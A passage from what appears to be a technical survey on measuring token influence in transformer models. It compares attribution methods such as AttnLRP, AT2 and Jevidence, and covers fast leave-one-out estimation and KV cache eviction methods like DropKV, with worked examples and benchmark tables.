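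Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one. In tests on BERT by You et al., the correlation between its scores and the effect of deleting a token was −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDb.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the answer's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. For a linear function such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the first input gets w₁x₁, which is exactly the change from setting that input to zero.

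Relevance is harder to divide in attention because attention multiplies its weights by values, and the weights depend on products of queries and keys. A version called CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance back through the values. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

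You et al. prove that the equal split makes the scores depend on how we write the function. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the bracket, then splits the bracket's share equally, giving 6 each to x₁ and x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
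|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting each input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

An experiment confirmed the problem in a small attention model that recognises handwritten digits and has no softmax. This lets the model multiply either queries by keys or keys by values first and get the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so consistency alone doesn't make a score accurate. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this reordering, so the experiment is better evidence of a flaw in the rule than of the size of the error in real models.

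The softmax rule seems to matter more in practice. To see what it does in one head, divide the relevance of each entry of o by the entry itself, and call the resulting vector r. CP-LRP gives token j's value the relevance a_j (r · v_j), which corresponds to zeroing the token. AttnLRP's rules together give the token's attention score the relevance

½ s_j a_j r · (v_j − o)

This does include the subtraction of o. But the rule also multiplies the gradient by the score s_j, so it estimates the effect of moving the score to 0, whereas deletion moves it to −∞. Zero also has no special meaning for softmax. Adding 5 to every score changes the relevance even though the attention weights stay the same.

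You et al. give two other reasons to distrust the rule. When attention is uniform, it can spread relevance evenly over tokens that have no effect. It also relies on a linear approximation, which misses large changes from removing a token. To locate the error in BERT, they skipped the softmax step in some layers and used the CP-LRP rule there. The table shows the correlation with leave-one-out scores.

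| Layers that skip the softmax step | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| none (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| all (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, nearly all the improvement comes from layers 7 to 12. Layer 10 has the largest effect of any single layer, raising the correlation to 0.32 by itself. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The IMDb results support this only for the middle layers, since skipping the step in only the last three layers lowers the correlation. You et al. suggest that words in longer reviews are more strongly correlated with each other, which could explain why CP-LRP helps so little on IMDb.

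The best correlation, 0.55, accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variance in the leave-one-out scores. Passing relevance through the values alone avoids the error in the softmax rule, but ignores how attention shifts to the other tokens when one is deleted.

### Estimating the effect of blocking image regions

Wahba and colleagues' first-order knockout score accounts for this redistribution. They use it in models that describe images, where the tokens to block are small patches of the image. For a set R of patches, the estimated drop in a word's logit from blocking them in one head is

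Σ_{j∈R} a_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_{j∈R} a_j)

G_j is again the logit's derivative with respect to the attention weight on patch j, and Ḡ is the weighted average. If a head's attention to an object raises the word's logit and its attention to the background lowers it, the two effects could cancel when the whole image is blocked. Wahba and colleagues therefore include only patches with G_j above Ḡ, whose removal should lower the logit.

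They checked the estimate by blocking these patches, one head at a time. For each of about 900 to 1,100 words per model, they ranked the heads by estimated drop and by measured drop. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.999 in all six models.

This is much easier to predict than the total influence of a token. Wahba and colleagues read the logit directly after the head's own layer, so only that layer's feed-forward part and the normalisations can make the response nonlinear. Their test ranked heads for a given word, so it doesn't measure how well the score would rank individual patches.

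In a test that included the later layers, they selected the heads with the highest knockout scores for each word, usually around 60 to 70 out of more than a thousand, and blocked all of them at once from attending to the image. The word's final log-probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 nats for objects in photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04 nats. Blocking the heads that attended most to the image had, on average, no more than 37 per cent of the effect of blocking those with the highest knockout scores.

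For a single word, exact knockouts take only about 1.5 times as long as the estimate, but for a batch of 1,024 words they take 11 to 13 times as long.

To make their final heatmaps, Wahba and colleagues keep only the positive part of G_j within the selected heads, smooth it and combine it across heads, so a patch's brightness doesn't estimate the effect of blocking it. The maps still identify influential regions. In all six models, replacing the brightest parts of the PASCAL VOC photographs with the dataset's average colour lowered the words' probabilities more than replacing the parts with the most attention.

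## How can the influence of every token in a long prompt be computed affordably?

Exact leave-one-out scores for a prompt of n tokens take n further runs of the model, each on n − 1 tokens. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the model has to process 10,000 × 9,999 tokens, or about 100 million. A model with P parameters needs roughly 2P arithmetic operations per token, so with 70 billion parameters the total is 1.4 × 10^19 operations, about 10,000 times as many as for reading the prompt once. An A100 graphics processor working at its peak rate would take more than twelve hours. (This count leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which makes long prompts costlier still.)

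We can reduce the cost by organising the deletions better, by estimating their effects from derivatives, or by training a formula to predict them.

### Fewer and smaller runs

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce computation, one of which loses no accuracy. Deleting token i leaves the keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged, so we can reuse those from the original run and recompute only the n − i tokens that follow. Over all n deletions, this halves the number of tokens processed, from n(n − 1) to n(n − 1)/2. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a 1.6-fold speed-up. Unlike eviction from the KV cache, this method also closes the relay path.

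Testing groups of tokens before individual tokens saves more computation. The first stage divides the 10,000 tokens into 100 groups of 100, deletes each group in turn, and keeps only the three groups with the largest effects. The second stage joins those three into a 300-token prompt and deletes its tokens one at a time. The first stage processes 100 × 9,900 tokens and the second 300 × 299, for a total of about 1.1 million instead of 100 million.

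This works only if a group's effect reflects the effects of its parts. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each involve several Wikipedia paragraphs, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of deleting its sentences. But a group can contain two influential tokens whose effects cancel, and if two groups state the same fact, deleting either may change little. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the prompt first. The second stage also scores tokens in a shortened prompt, where softmax spreads its weight over 300 tokens instead of 10,000. A token's score can therefore differ from its score in the full prompt, even if the first stage kept the right groups.

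The last way to reduce computation is to use a smaller stand-in model. The large model generates the answer, and a smaller model from the same family computes how each deletion changes the log-probability of that answer. On HotpotQA sentences, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88. Stand-ins from a different family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse.

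The table applies Liu and colleagues' cost formulas to the 10,000-token prompt.

| Method | Tokens processed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Delete each token, 70B model | 100 million | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| The same, reusing earlier keys and values | 50 million | 7.0 × 10^18 |
| Delete 100 groups, then the tokens of three groups | 1.1 million | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Delete each token, 8B model | 100 million | 1.6 × 10^18 |
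| All three savings together | 0.55 million | 8.8 × 10^15 |

With all three, scoring the prompt takes about six times as much computation as one reading of it by the 70B model.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the combined savings exceeded a factor of 300, and scoring an answer took one-thirtieth as long as generating it. The prompts were shorter than our example, averaging about 1,200 to 4,100 tokens, and the units were 38 to 50 sentences or paragraphs rather than single tokens.

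Their main measure of error was how well a method ranked the units whose exact scores were statistical outliers. This suits question answering, where a few sentences usually determine the answer, but it ignores the sizes of the scores and the order of the other units. The correlations have a similar weakness, because a few very influential sentences can produce a high correlation even if the rest are in the wrong order. Faster scoring was also somewhat less accurate. On HotpotQA, agreement with the evidence that human annotators had marked was about 10 per cent lower at a 300-fold speed-up than with exact scores.

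Choosing candidates with the small model and then scoring only those with the large one can recover some of this accuracy. The ten sentences that the 8B model ranked highest included 85 per cent of the 70B model's outliers, so the large model would never score the other 15 per cent.

### One function for all partial deletions

None of these shortcuts comes with a limit on its error. Liaw and colleagues prove one for a method that estimates all the deletions together. They give every token i a number w_i, which fades the token out of all attention layers as it goes from 0 to 1, and treat the answer's log-probability as a function φ of all n numbers. Its Taylor series around the full prompt is

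φ(w) = φ(0) + Σ_i c_i w_i + Σ_{i,j} c_ij w_i w_j + Σ_{i,j,k} c_ijk w_i w_j w_k + …

Deleting only token i means setting w_i = 1 and leaving the others at 0, so the leave-one-out influence is

c_i + c_ii + c_iii + …

One backward pass gives every c_i. The later terms are harder to compute. The second-order terms c_ii are the diagonal of a table with n² entries, which is 100 million for our prompt, and the third-order terms are the diagonal of a table with 10^12 entries, so we want to compute the diagonals without computing the full tables.

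Random directions make this possible. Suppose the table for two tokens has entries c_11 = 3, c_22 = 2 and c_12 = c_21 = 1. Multiplying the table by the direction (1, 1) gives (4, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −1). Multiplying each result, entry by entry, by the direction that produced it gives (4, 3) and (2, 1). Their average is (3, 2), the diagonal of the table, because the interaction between the tokens enters the two results with opposite signs and cancels.

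With many tokens and a random sample of directions, the interactions cancel only approximately. For the third and higher orders, real random numbers don't work, because their squares are never negative, so terms such as c_ijj would not average out. Liaw and colleagues therefore use random complex numbers whose squares average to zero.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random direction g, with one complex number per token.
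2. Compute the gradient of φ at w = zg, where z is a symbol instead of a number, and keep all powers of z up to N − 1. The coefficient of z gives 2 Σ_j c_ij g_j for every token i, the coefficient of z² gives the third-order sums, and so on.
3. Multiply each sum by the matching power of the complex conjugate of g_i and rescale, which gives an estimate of c_ii, c_iii and the later diagonal terms.
4. Repeat for m directions and average the results, leaving out the largest and smallest values because a few may be extreme.
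5. Use the same results to estimate how uncertain each token's score is, and delete the K most uncertain tokens exactly.

Each direction takes more computation than an ordinary run, since the powers of z have to go through both the forward and the backward pass.

### The stability condition and the guarantee

For this to work, the higher-order terms must shrink quickly. Sam Gunn introduced a suitable condition, called stability, in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026), which estimates how a trained model would have differed without some of its training examples. Take the square root of the sum of the squares of all coefficients of order r, and call it ‖T_r‖. The function is stable if, for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1,

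‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

where α(B) should not grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues' proof uses B = 4, so the limit on the coefficients falls by a factor of four with each order. Cutting the series off after N = log₄(1/ε) orders then causes an error of at most ε·α(4)/3.

Stability also limits how many tokens can have uncertain scores. The noise in token i's estimate comes from that token's own interactions, and the sum of the squares of all interactions is bounded. With φ scaled so that α(4) = 1, Liaw and colleagues show that the sum of s_i² over all tokens is at most 1/16, where s_i is their limit on the noise in token i's estimate from one direction. For ε = 0.01, at most six tokens can have s_i above 0.1, however long the prompt is. Deleting each of those tokens and rerunning the model gives its influence exactly. For the others, averaging about 100 directions reduces noise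 of 0.1 to 0.01.

Applying the random directions to the gradient is what makes this cheap. Gunn's original method applies them to the function itself and gets only one number per direction, so every token's estimate contains noise from all the interactions in the prompt. The number of evaluations then grows as log(n)/ε². Liaw and colleagues' method estimates all n scores to within ε·α(4), with 99 per cent probability, using

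O(√log(1/ε) / ε)

evaluations, or n if that is smaller. The prompt length doesn't appear in the formula.

They also prove that no method that uses only the model's values, gradients and derivatives of the gradient along chosen directions can do better, up to a constant factor. The proof takes φ(w) = wᵀAw for a random matrix A. The leave-one-out values are then the diagonal entries of A, and each query gives only two products of A with a vector. After too few queries, at least half the diagonal entries are still uncertain, and the largest error among so many entries is probably large. A method that uses the network's internal computations could still be faster.

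The constants in the upper bound matter a great deal at realistic prompt lengths. Liaw and colleagues' proof sets m = 256 [N + log(1/δ)] / (ε√N) and K = 16√N / ε, where δ is the probability of failure. For ε = 1/16 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 19,500 evaluations, so deleting each token in turn would take fewer evaluations for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. For ε = 0.01, the break-even length is about 114,000 tokens. The method may need far fewer directions in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover using fewer.

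Stability is also a demanding assumption for attention. In the series for a single head, the term of order r is proportional to a_j^r, so with B = 4 we need (4a_j)^r to stay bounded as r grows, which fails if a_j is above 0.25. One head that gives an ordinary token half its attention therefore makes α(4) infinite, unless the rest of the network cancels the effect. The proof formally replaces softmax with a polynomial, which makes α(4) finite but possibly enormous. An attention sink outside the scored text helps, because a start marker with a weight of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for all the other tokens. But many trained heads focus sharply on one token for some queries, so the condition probably fails for at least some prompts.

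### The test on Llama-3.2-1B

Liaw and colleagues tried the method on their prompt of twelve short passages, with one fading number per passage. The gradient was largest for the passage containing the answer, so they measured that passage's influence exactly by actually deleting it, and kept it in the prompt while estimating the influence of the other eleven. Each of 128 trials used eight random directions and up to four orders.

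With the same number of directions, the estimates varied less between trials than those from Gunn's approach. The predicted uncertainty exceeded the actual variation for the plotted passages, so it was a conservative guide to which scores to check exactly. The estimated size of the coefficients fell with each order from the first to the fourth.

This is consistent with stability but is weak evidence for it. Stability must hold for every order, and the calculation excluded the passage most likely to violate it. One prompt of twelve units also can't show whether α(4) stays constant as prompts grow, and the method's main advantage depends on that. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that deleting all twelve passages might have been faster.

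### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights averaged over all heads predict influence poorly, but some heads may be much better guides than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn which ones from measured removals. Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θ_h and scores token i by

Σ_h θ_h · (average attention from the answer's tokens to token i in head h)

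AT2 fits its coefficients θ_h on 2,000 prompts, running each one 32 times with a random half of its tokens masked. It chooses the coefficients that make the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate best with the answer's log-odds. This takes about 64,000 runs, as many as exact deletion would need for six or seven prompts of 10,000 tokens. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the system has to recompute the attention weights. The AT2 package on PyPI links to ready-made coefficients for a few popular models, so users of those models can skip the training.

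Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the reasoning text of a distilled DeepSeek model. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences, and how well summed scores ranked the effects of random removals. AT2 beat gradients and averaged attention on both measures. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear formula to each prompt, which takes at least 32 runs per prompt. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

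However, AT2 learns to predict the average effect of removing a token when a random half of the prompt is missing, which can differ from the token's leave-one-out influence. Suppose the prompt states a fact twice, and the answer's log-odds fall by 6 only if both statements are missing. Each statement then has a leave-one-out influence of 0. When a random half of the prompt is missing, the other statement is absent half the time, so removing either one lowers the log-odds by 3 on average.

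*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) trains directly on leave-one-out effects, measured by deleting one sentence, table row or heading at a time. It works with models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Its formula also gives each head one coefficient for its attention from the last position of the prompt and another for its average attention from the few positions before that. Fitting the formula took about 379,000 deletions, one per unit, across 44,747 mostly short training prompts. The trained formula adds 2 to 7 per cent to the time of a run, while exact leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as a run with Jevidence.

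The table shows how often, over 3,279 questions, each method's top-ranked unit was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. The first two models were trained to make such choices, and the other two are ordinary chat models. ContextCite fits a linear formula to 128 random removals for each prompt.

| Model | Jevidence | Exact leave-one-out | AT2 | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large (Gemma) | 90.3% | 78.4% | 54.9% | 86.4% |
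| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 85.1% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.9% | 73.2% | 45.3% | 81.2% |

Jevidence beats the scores it was trained to predict, so these percentages can't measure how accurately it estimates them. Cheng and colleagues say they want to find evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. Jevidence's lead over exact scores was smallest where influence was easy to detect. On questions where deleting one of the marked units lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05, it led by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B. On the remaining questions it led by 20 to 42 points.

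Leave-one-out training accounts for less of Jevidence's improvement over AT2 than the change in where attention is read. When Cheng and colleagues changed AT2 into Jevidence step by step, switching from random removals to single deletions raised the average over eight models from 56.0 to 63.1 per cent. Reading attention from the positions before the last one then raised it to 83.5 per cent. AT2 was also used outside its intended setting, since it normally reads attention from a generated answer and these models don't generate one.

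### Where the learned scores fail

Learned scores can be fragile. On questions about financial reports, Jevidence's top choice for Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B was right 69.3 per cent of the time, against 96.6 per cent for ContextCite. Averaging attention over seven preceding positions instead of eight would have raised Jevidence's accuracy to 93.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues had chosen eight using separate validation questions, which did not reveal the problem. Exact leave-one-out also found marked evidence more often than Jevidence in four of the 24 models they compared, all untuned Qwen3 models.

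Masking can't fully hide a token in recent Qwen models that have linear-attention layers, because the running state in those layers still includes the token's information. To train AT2 on these models, Cheng and colleagues had to cut the tokens from the input instead. The linear-attention layers also provide no attention weights for a learned score to use, so AT2 and Jevidence capture only part of how information moves. This may be one reason Jevidence was less accurate on the untuned Qwen3.6-27B than on Gemma-4-31B, although AT2 did slightly better on the Qwen model.

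Liaw and colleagues' method would need a new way to fade a token out of the running state. Exact deletion by cutting still works, and it can reuse earlier computation if the system saves the running state at each point where a deletion starts.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Access needed | Cost for a new 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deletion with reuse | exact, apart from rounding | answer probabilities and the KV cache | 10,000 runs of half length on average |
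| Groups and a stand-in model | none | the answer's text and a smaller related model | about 400 runs of the small model, most of them short |
| Random directions | error within ε·α(4) with chosen probability, if stable | derivatives through the whole network, in complex numbers | 10,000 runs for a guarantee at ε = 1/16, unknown in practice |
| AT2 | none | attention weights and 64,000 training runs | less than half a run |
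| Jevidence | none | attention weights and about 424,000 short training runs | 2 to 7 per cent of a run, at the lengths tested |

To get accurate scores for the tokens that matter most, it makes sense to pick candidates with a method that takes little compute, then measure the exact effect of deleting each one from the full prompt. In our example, we could delete each of the 100 groups in turn, then each of the 300 tokens in the three strongest groups, always from the full prompt. If those three groups are spread evenly through the text and we reuse the keys and values from before each deletion, the model processes about 2 million tokens, a fiftieth of the original 100 million. This gives exact scores for the 300 tokens, but only a group score for each of the other 9,700.

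## Do single-token scores show which groups of tokens can be dropped?

A single-token score measures the effect of removing one token while every other token stays, but people often use such scores to drop many tokens at once, for example 95 per cent of a KV cache. Dropping several tokens together may do considerable damage even if each seems harmless to drop alone. It may also be safe to drop a pair of tokens that each seem important.

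### The change from removing a set

Let J be the set of tokens to remove from one head, and a_J their total attention weight. Removing them multiplies every remaining weight by 1/(1 − a_J), so the algebra for a single token carries over with sums in place of single terms:

o′ − o = [Σ_{i∈J} a_i (o − v_i)] / (1 − a_J)

Zhang and colleagues base their eviction method, DropKV, on this formula. Like the formula for one token, it is exact only for fixed inputs. It also equals a_J (o′ − v̄_J), where v̄_J is the weighted average of the removed values. A set is therefore safe to drop if its average value matches the average of the tokens that stay, even if no individual value in the set does.

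To see how the single-token changes combine, write δ_j for the change from removing token j alone. Then

o′ − o = Σ_{j∈J} [(1 − a_j) / (1 − a_J)] δ_j

The change from dropping several tokens together is the sum of the changes from dropping each one alone, each multiplied by a factor of at least 1. This factor can be well above 1 even when every attention weight is tiny. For example, dropping 1,000 tokens that each have a weight of 0.0005 removes half the attention, which makes the factor about 2.

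Suppose a query gives five tokens a weight of 0.2 each, and their values are 3, −3, 1, 1 and −2. The output is 0. Dropping one token changes the output by a quarter of that token's value, with the sign reversed.

| Values dropped | Changes one at a time | Sum of these | Change when dropped together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 3 and 1 | −0.75 and −0.25 | −1.00 | −1.33 |
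| −3 and −2 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 3 and −3 | −0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If we chose two tokens to drop by their single-token scores, we would pick the two with value 1, and dropping both moves the output by 0.67. The best pair to drop is 3 and −3, whose individual changes are the largest but cancel exactly.

Finding the best set therefore means comparing combinations, and there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 tokens out of 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses a puzzle called Balanced Partition, which asks whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups of equal size and equal sum. If we make each integer the value of a token and give all the tokens the same weight, the output is the mean of the integers.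 Dropping half of the tokens leaves the output unchanged only if the two halves have the same sum. With 2, 5, 7 and 10, we can drop 2 and 10, because both halves sum to 12. A fast way to find the best set to drop would therefore solve every such puzzle. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and typical ones may be much easier.

### When ranking tokens singly is nearly optimal

DropKV ignores combinations and drops the k tokens with the smallest individual changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is close to the best choice under two conditions on the candidates for eviction. Every candidate's weight must be at most some ε with kε < 1. The vectors o − v_i must also lean in a common direction, which means that there is a vector u of length 1 and a constant c > 0 such that

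u · (o − v_i) ≥ c ‖o − v_i‖

for every candidate i. The change from DropKV's set is then at most

1 / [c (1 − ε)(1 − kε)]

times the change from the best set of k candidates.

The proof compares DropKV's set with the best set by the sum of the lengths of their individual changes, which DropKV makes as small as possible. By the triangle inequality, a set's joint change is at most 1/(1 − kε) times its sum, where the factor accounts for renormalisation. Each token's change has a component along the common direction u of at least c times its length, so the changes can cancel only in part, and any set's joint change is at least c(1 − ε) times its sum. The best set's sum is at least as large as DropKV's, so its joint change can't be much smaller than DropKV's.

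The example with five tokens does not meet the condition, because the values lie on both sides of the output. If only the tokens with values 3, 1 and 1 were candidates, their values would all lie on the same side, and ranking the tokens by their single-token scores would find the best pair.

Zhang and colleagues checked both conditions on prompts of 128,000 tokens. For each model, they checked roughly 25,000 to 32,000 combinations of layer, head and query.

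| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-512K | Qwen2.5-7B-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction condition holds | 91.2% | 91.1% | 76.5% |
| Median of the largest possible c | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.074 |
| Both conditions hold | 89.1% | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| Guaranteed factor where both hold, median | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Guaranteed factor where both hold, 95th percentile | 122 | 115 | 198 |

The direction condition is weak. With c = 0.107, a vector can point up to 84 degrees away from u, so the condition requires little more than that all the vectors lie on one side of a plane. It fails most often in early layers. It held in about 16 per cent of cases in Llama's first layer, and it held in fewer than 10 per cent in Qwen's first four layers.

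Attention sinks may be one reason it holds so often elsewhere. A strong sink keeps the output close to zero, so if the other tokens' values share a component, their vectors o − v_i all point partly in the same direction.

A guaranteed factor of 10 would still allow DropKV to cause ten times the smallest possible change. To find the actual ratio, Zhang and colleagues took 20 candidates at a time from prompts of about 2,000 tokens and tried every way of dropping 10 or 18 of the 20. In every group of tests, the median ratio of DropKV's change to the smallest possible change was at most 1.16, and the 95th percentile was at most 1.43. The highest ratio in any single case was 1.82.

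Ranking by attention weight alone did almost as well as DropKV on randomly chosen candidates. The value vectors made a difference where the two rankings disagreed most. In those cases, the median ratio was 1.03 for DropKV and 1.09 to 1.15 for attention, and the 95th percentile was 1.17 to 1.26 for DropKV and 1.49 to 1.58 for attention.

These ratios are good evidence for small sets, but they may be too favourable for eviction at a realistic scale. There are only 190 ways to drop 18 tokens out of 20, so there are few chances to find a set whose changes cancel. With many thousands of candidates, the changes in the best set could cancel far more completely, and DropKV would do worse by comparison.

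The theorem also covers only one query in one head. DropKV scores tokens over the last eight queries of the prompt, which multiplies the guaranteed factor by √8, or about 2.8. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set of keys and values, so the multiplier rises to √32, or about 5.7. The theorem also does not bound how the change affects the output of later layers.

### What the deletion formula adds in cache eviction

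Eviction benchmarks are a large-scale test of choices about which tokens to drop, because the system drops most of the cached tokens and must answer with the rest. They don't test total influence, since tokens processed before the eviction could already take in information from the dropped tokens and can still relay it.

Zhang and colleagues compared DropKV with SnapKV, which ranks tokens by attention weight from the same eight queries. They tested both methods on RULER and LongBench, keeping 5 per cent of the cache. RULER consists mostly of synthetic tasks, such as finding a sentence planted in a text, and the texts here were 128,000 tokens long. LongBench tests question answering, summarising and code completion on more natural documents.

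| Test and model | Full cache | SnapKV | DropKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| RULER, Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 |
| RULER, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| LongBench, Mistral-7B-512K | 40.2 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| LongBench, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 46.5 | 41.1 | 42.7 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole gap on RULER to the value vectors, but the two methods also differ in how they combine queries. SnapKV adds up the attention weights, while DropKV's sum of squares favours tokens that get a large weight from a single query, regardless of their value vectors. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.08 from one query and nothing from the other seven, and another gets 0.011 from each of the eight. The second has the higher sum (0.088 against 0.08), but the first has more than six times the sum of squares.

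The gain on RULER also comes mostly from two of the eleven tasks, both searches for a planted item. These two account for more than 90 per cent of the gain in Mistral and Qwen, and more than all of it in Llama, where the other tasks together got slightly worse.

Goel and colleagues also reported better accuracy after adding CAOTE's deletion score to attention-based methods. Because CAOTE evicts tokens in small steps, each new score reflects the evictions so far, which avoids part of the problem with groups.

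Go and Park compared PeekKV with two methods, HeadKV alone and HeadKV combined with a score called CriticalKV. The two differ in their use of values. CriticalKV multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its projected value vector, without subtracting the head's output, so it resembles zeroing more than deletion. Adding it to HeadKV raised accuracy on RULER from 80.6 to 81.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.1 to 74.9 per cent in Mistral-7B, but raised LongBench scores by only 0.3 points in each model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on RULER, CriticalKV was less than a point better than SnapKV in two models and 0.9 points worse in the third. Using value vectors seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the model and the task.

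### Which queries the scores come from

Every score for an attention head depends on a query, but the system has to evict tokens before the answer's queries are available. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* therefore has the model write a few short continuations of the prompt. Its method, LORE-KV, scores each cached token by the effect of deleting it, measured with the queries from these continuations and from the end of the prompt. It then discards the continuations, and the model writes the real answer from the reduced cache.

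In an ablation on LongBench with Mistral-7B and a budget of 128 cached tokens, queries from the prompt alone gave an average score of 35.87. A single continuation raised this to 39.81, which was 89 per cent of the gain from using several continuations (40.28). The full cache scored 42.51. The paper calls deletion scoring a minor refinement.

A separate comparison suggests that the scoring rule still matters somewhat. AnDPro, an earlier method, scores a token by a_j (o · v_j) and keeps those with high scores. It therefore tends to keep a token whose value equals the head's output, even though dropping that token would leave the output unchanged according to the deletion formula. When AnDPro used the same continuation queries as LORE-KV, it did worse at every matched amount of extra computation. With that extra computation, LORE-KV took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long per prompt as ordinary AnDPro.

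PeekKV also takes its queries from the answer, at the first token with content. Go and Park tested this choice by going back to prompt signals in two steps.

| Llama-3.1-8B | RULER, 10% of the cache | HumanEval (writing code), 40% of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| PeekKV | 89.9 | 72.0 |
| Token scores from the prompt | 89.3 | 66.5 |
| Token scores and head scores from the prompt | 78.7 | 62.2 |

The head scores determine how many tokens each group of heads may keep. On RULER, these scores mattered far more than the choice of tokens within a group. A ranking of tokens inside one head doesn't show how much of the shared budget that head should get.

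Go and Park also found a failure that comes from scoring tokens individually. When PeekKV kept only 3 per cent of the cache, it located the right words but often dropped the last tokens of multi-token words. The model presumably uses those tokens only once it has begun to write the word, so they score low at the first content token. Scoring at a second content token raised accuracy on RULER by 6.2 points. DropKV guards against the same problem more crudely, by giving each token the highest score in a window of eleven neighbouring tokens, so that adjacent tokens tend to be kept or dropped together.

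### How many tokens a head has to keep

Mudarisov and colleagues measure how small the remaining set can be. They define the effective attention set size as the smallest N for which a model's average loss stays within a chosen tolerance when every query, in every head and layer, uses only the N tokens with the highest attention weights. In their main experiments they leave these tokens' weights unchanged, so dropping the other tokens is zeroing rather than renormalised deletion.

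On web text in windows of 1,024 tokens, the number of tokens needed to keep the loss within 5 per cent of its normal value was 14 in Mistral-7B, 16 in Llama-3-8B, 33 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 85 in Llama-2-7B and 226 in Gemma-7B. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised the loss much more. Ranking tokens by attention weight times value norm gave similar numbers in most models, but lowered Llama-2-7B's number to 60.

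Each query in each head has its own set of 14 tokens, and together these sets may cover the whole 1,024-token prompt, so the numbers don't mean that Mistral needs only 14 of the prompt's tokens. The sets are also selected using attention weights over the full context, including tokens that an eviction system would already have deleted. A cache used for many future queries will usually have to hold more than 14 tokens.

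The number of tokens required grows with the length of the context. Mudarisov and colleagues measured the loss on the same 128 final tokens while giving the models more and more of the preceding text. The table shows the set sizes for a 5 per cent tolerance.

| Context length | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 |
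| Gemma-7B | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 |

When the context was eight times longer, a head here needed five to seven times as many tokens, so the share of the context it needed shrank slowly. The added text also improved the full models' predictions, so some of it was useful.

To distinguish useful text from text that only competes for attention, Mudarisov and colleagues used questions that depend on one stated fact, such as where a person is, and surrounded the fact with up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated background. On average, the number of tokens that received more attention than a token of the fact rose about 50-fold, and the fact's total attention weight fell to 44 per cent of its original level.

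A simple model shows why this can happen even if the head gets better at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. If K of L tokens are useful, and each of the others has a probability p of outranking the weakest useful one, then a head has to keep on average

K + (L − K) p

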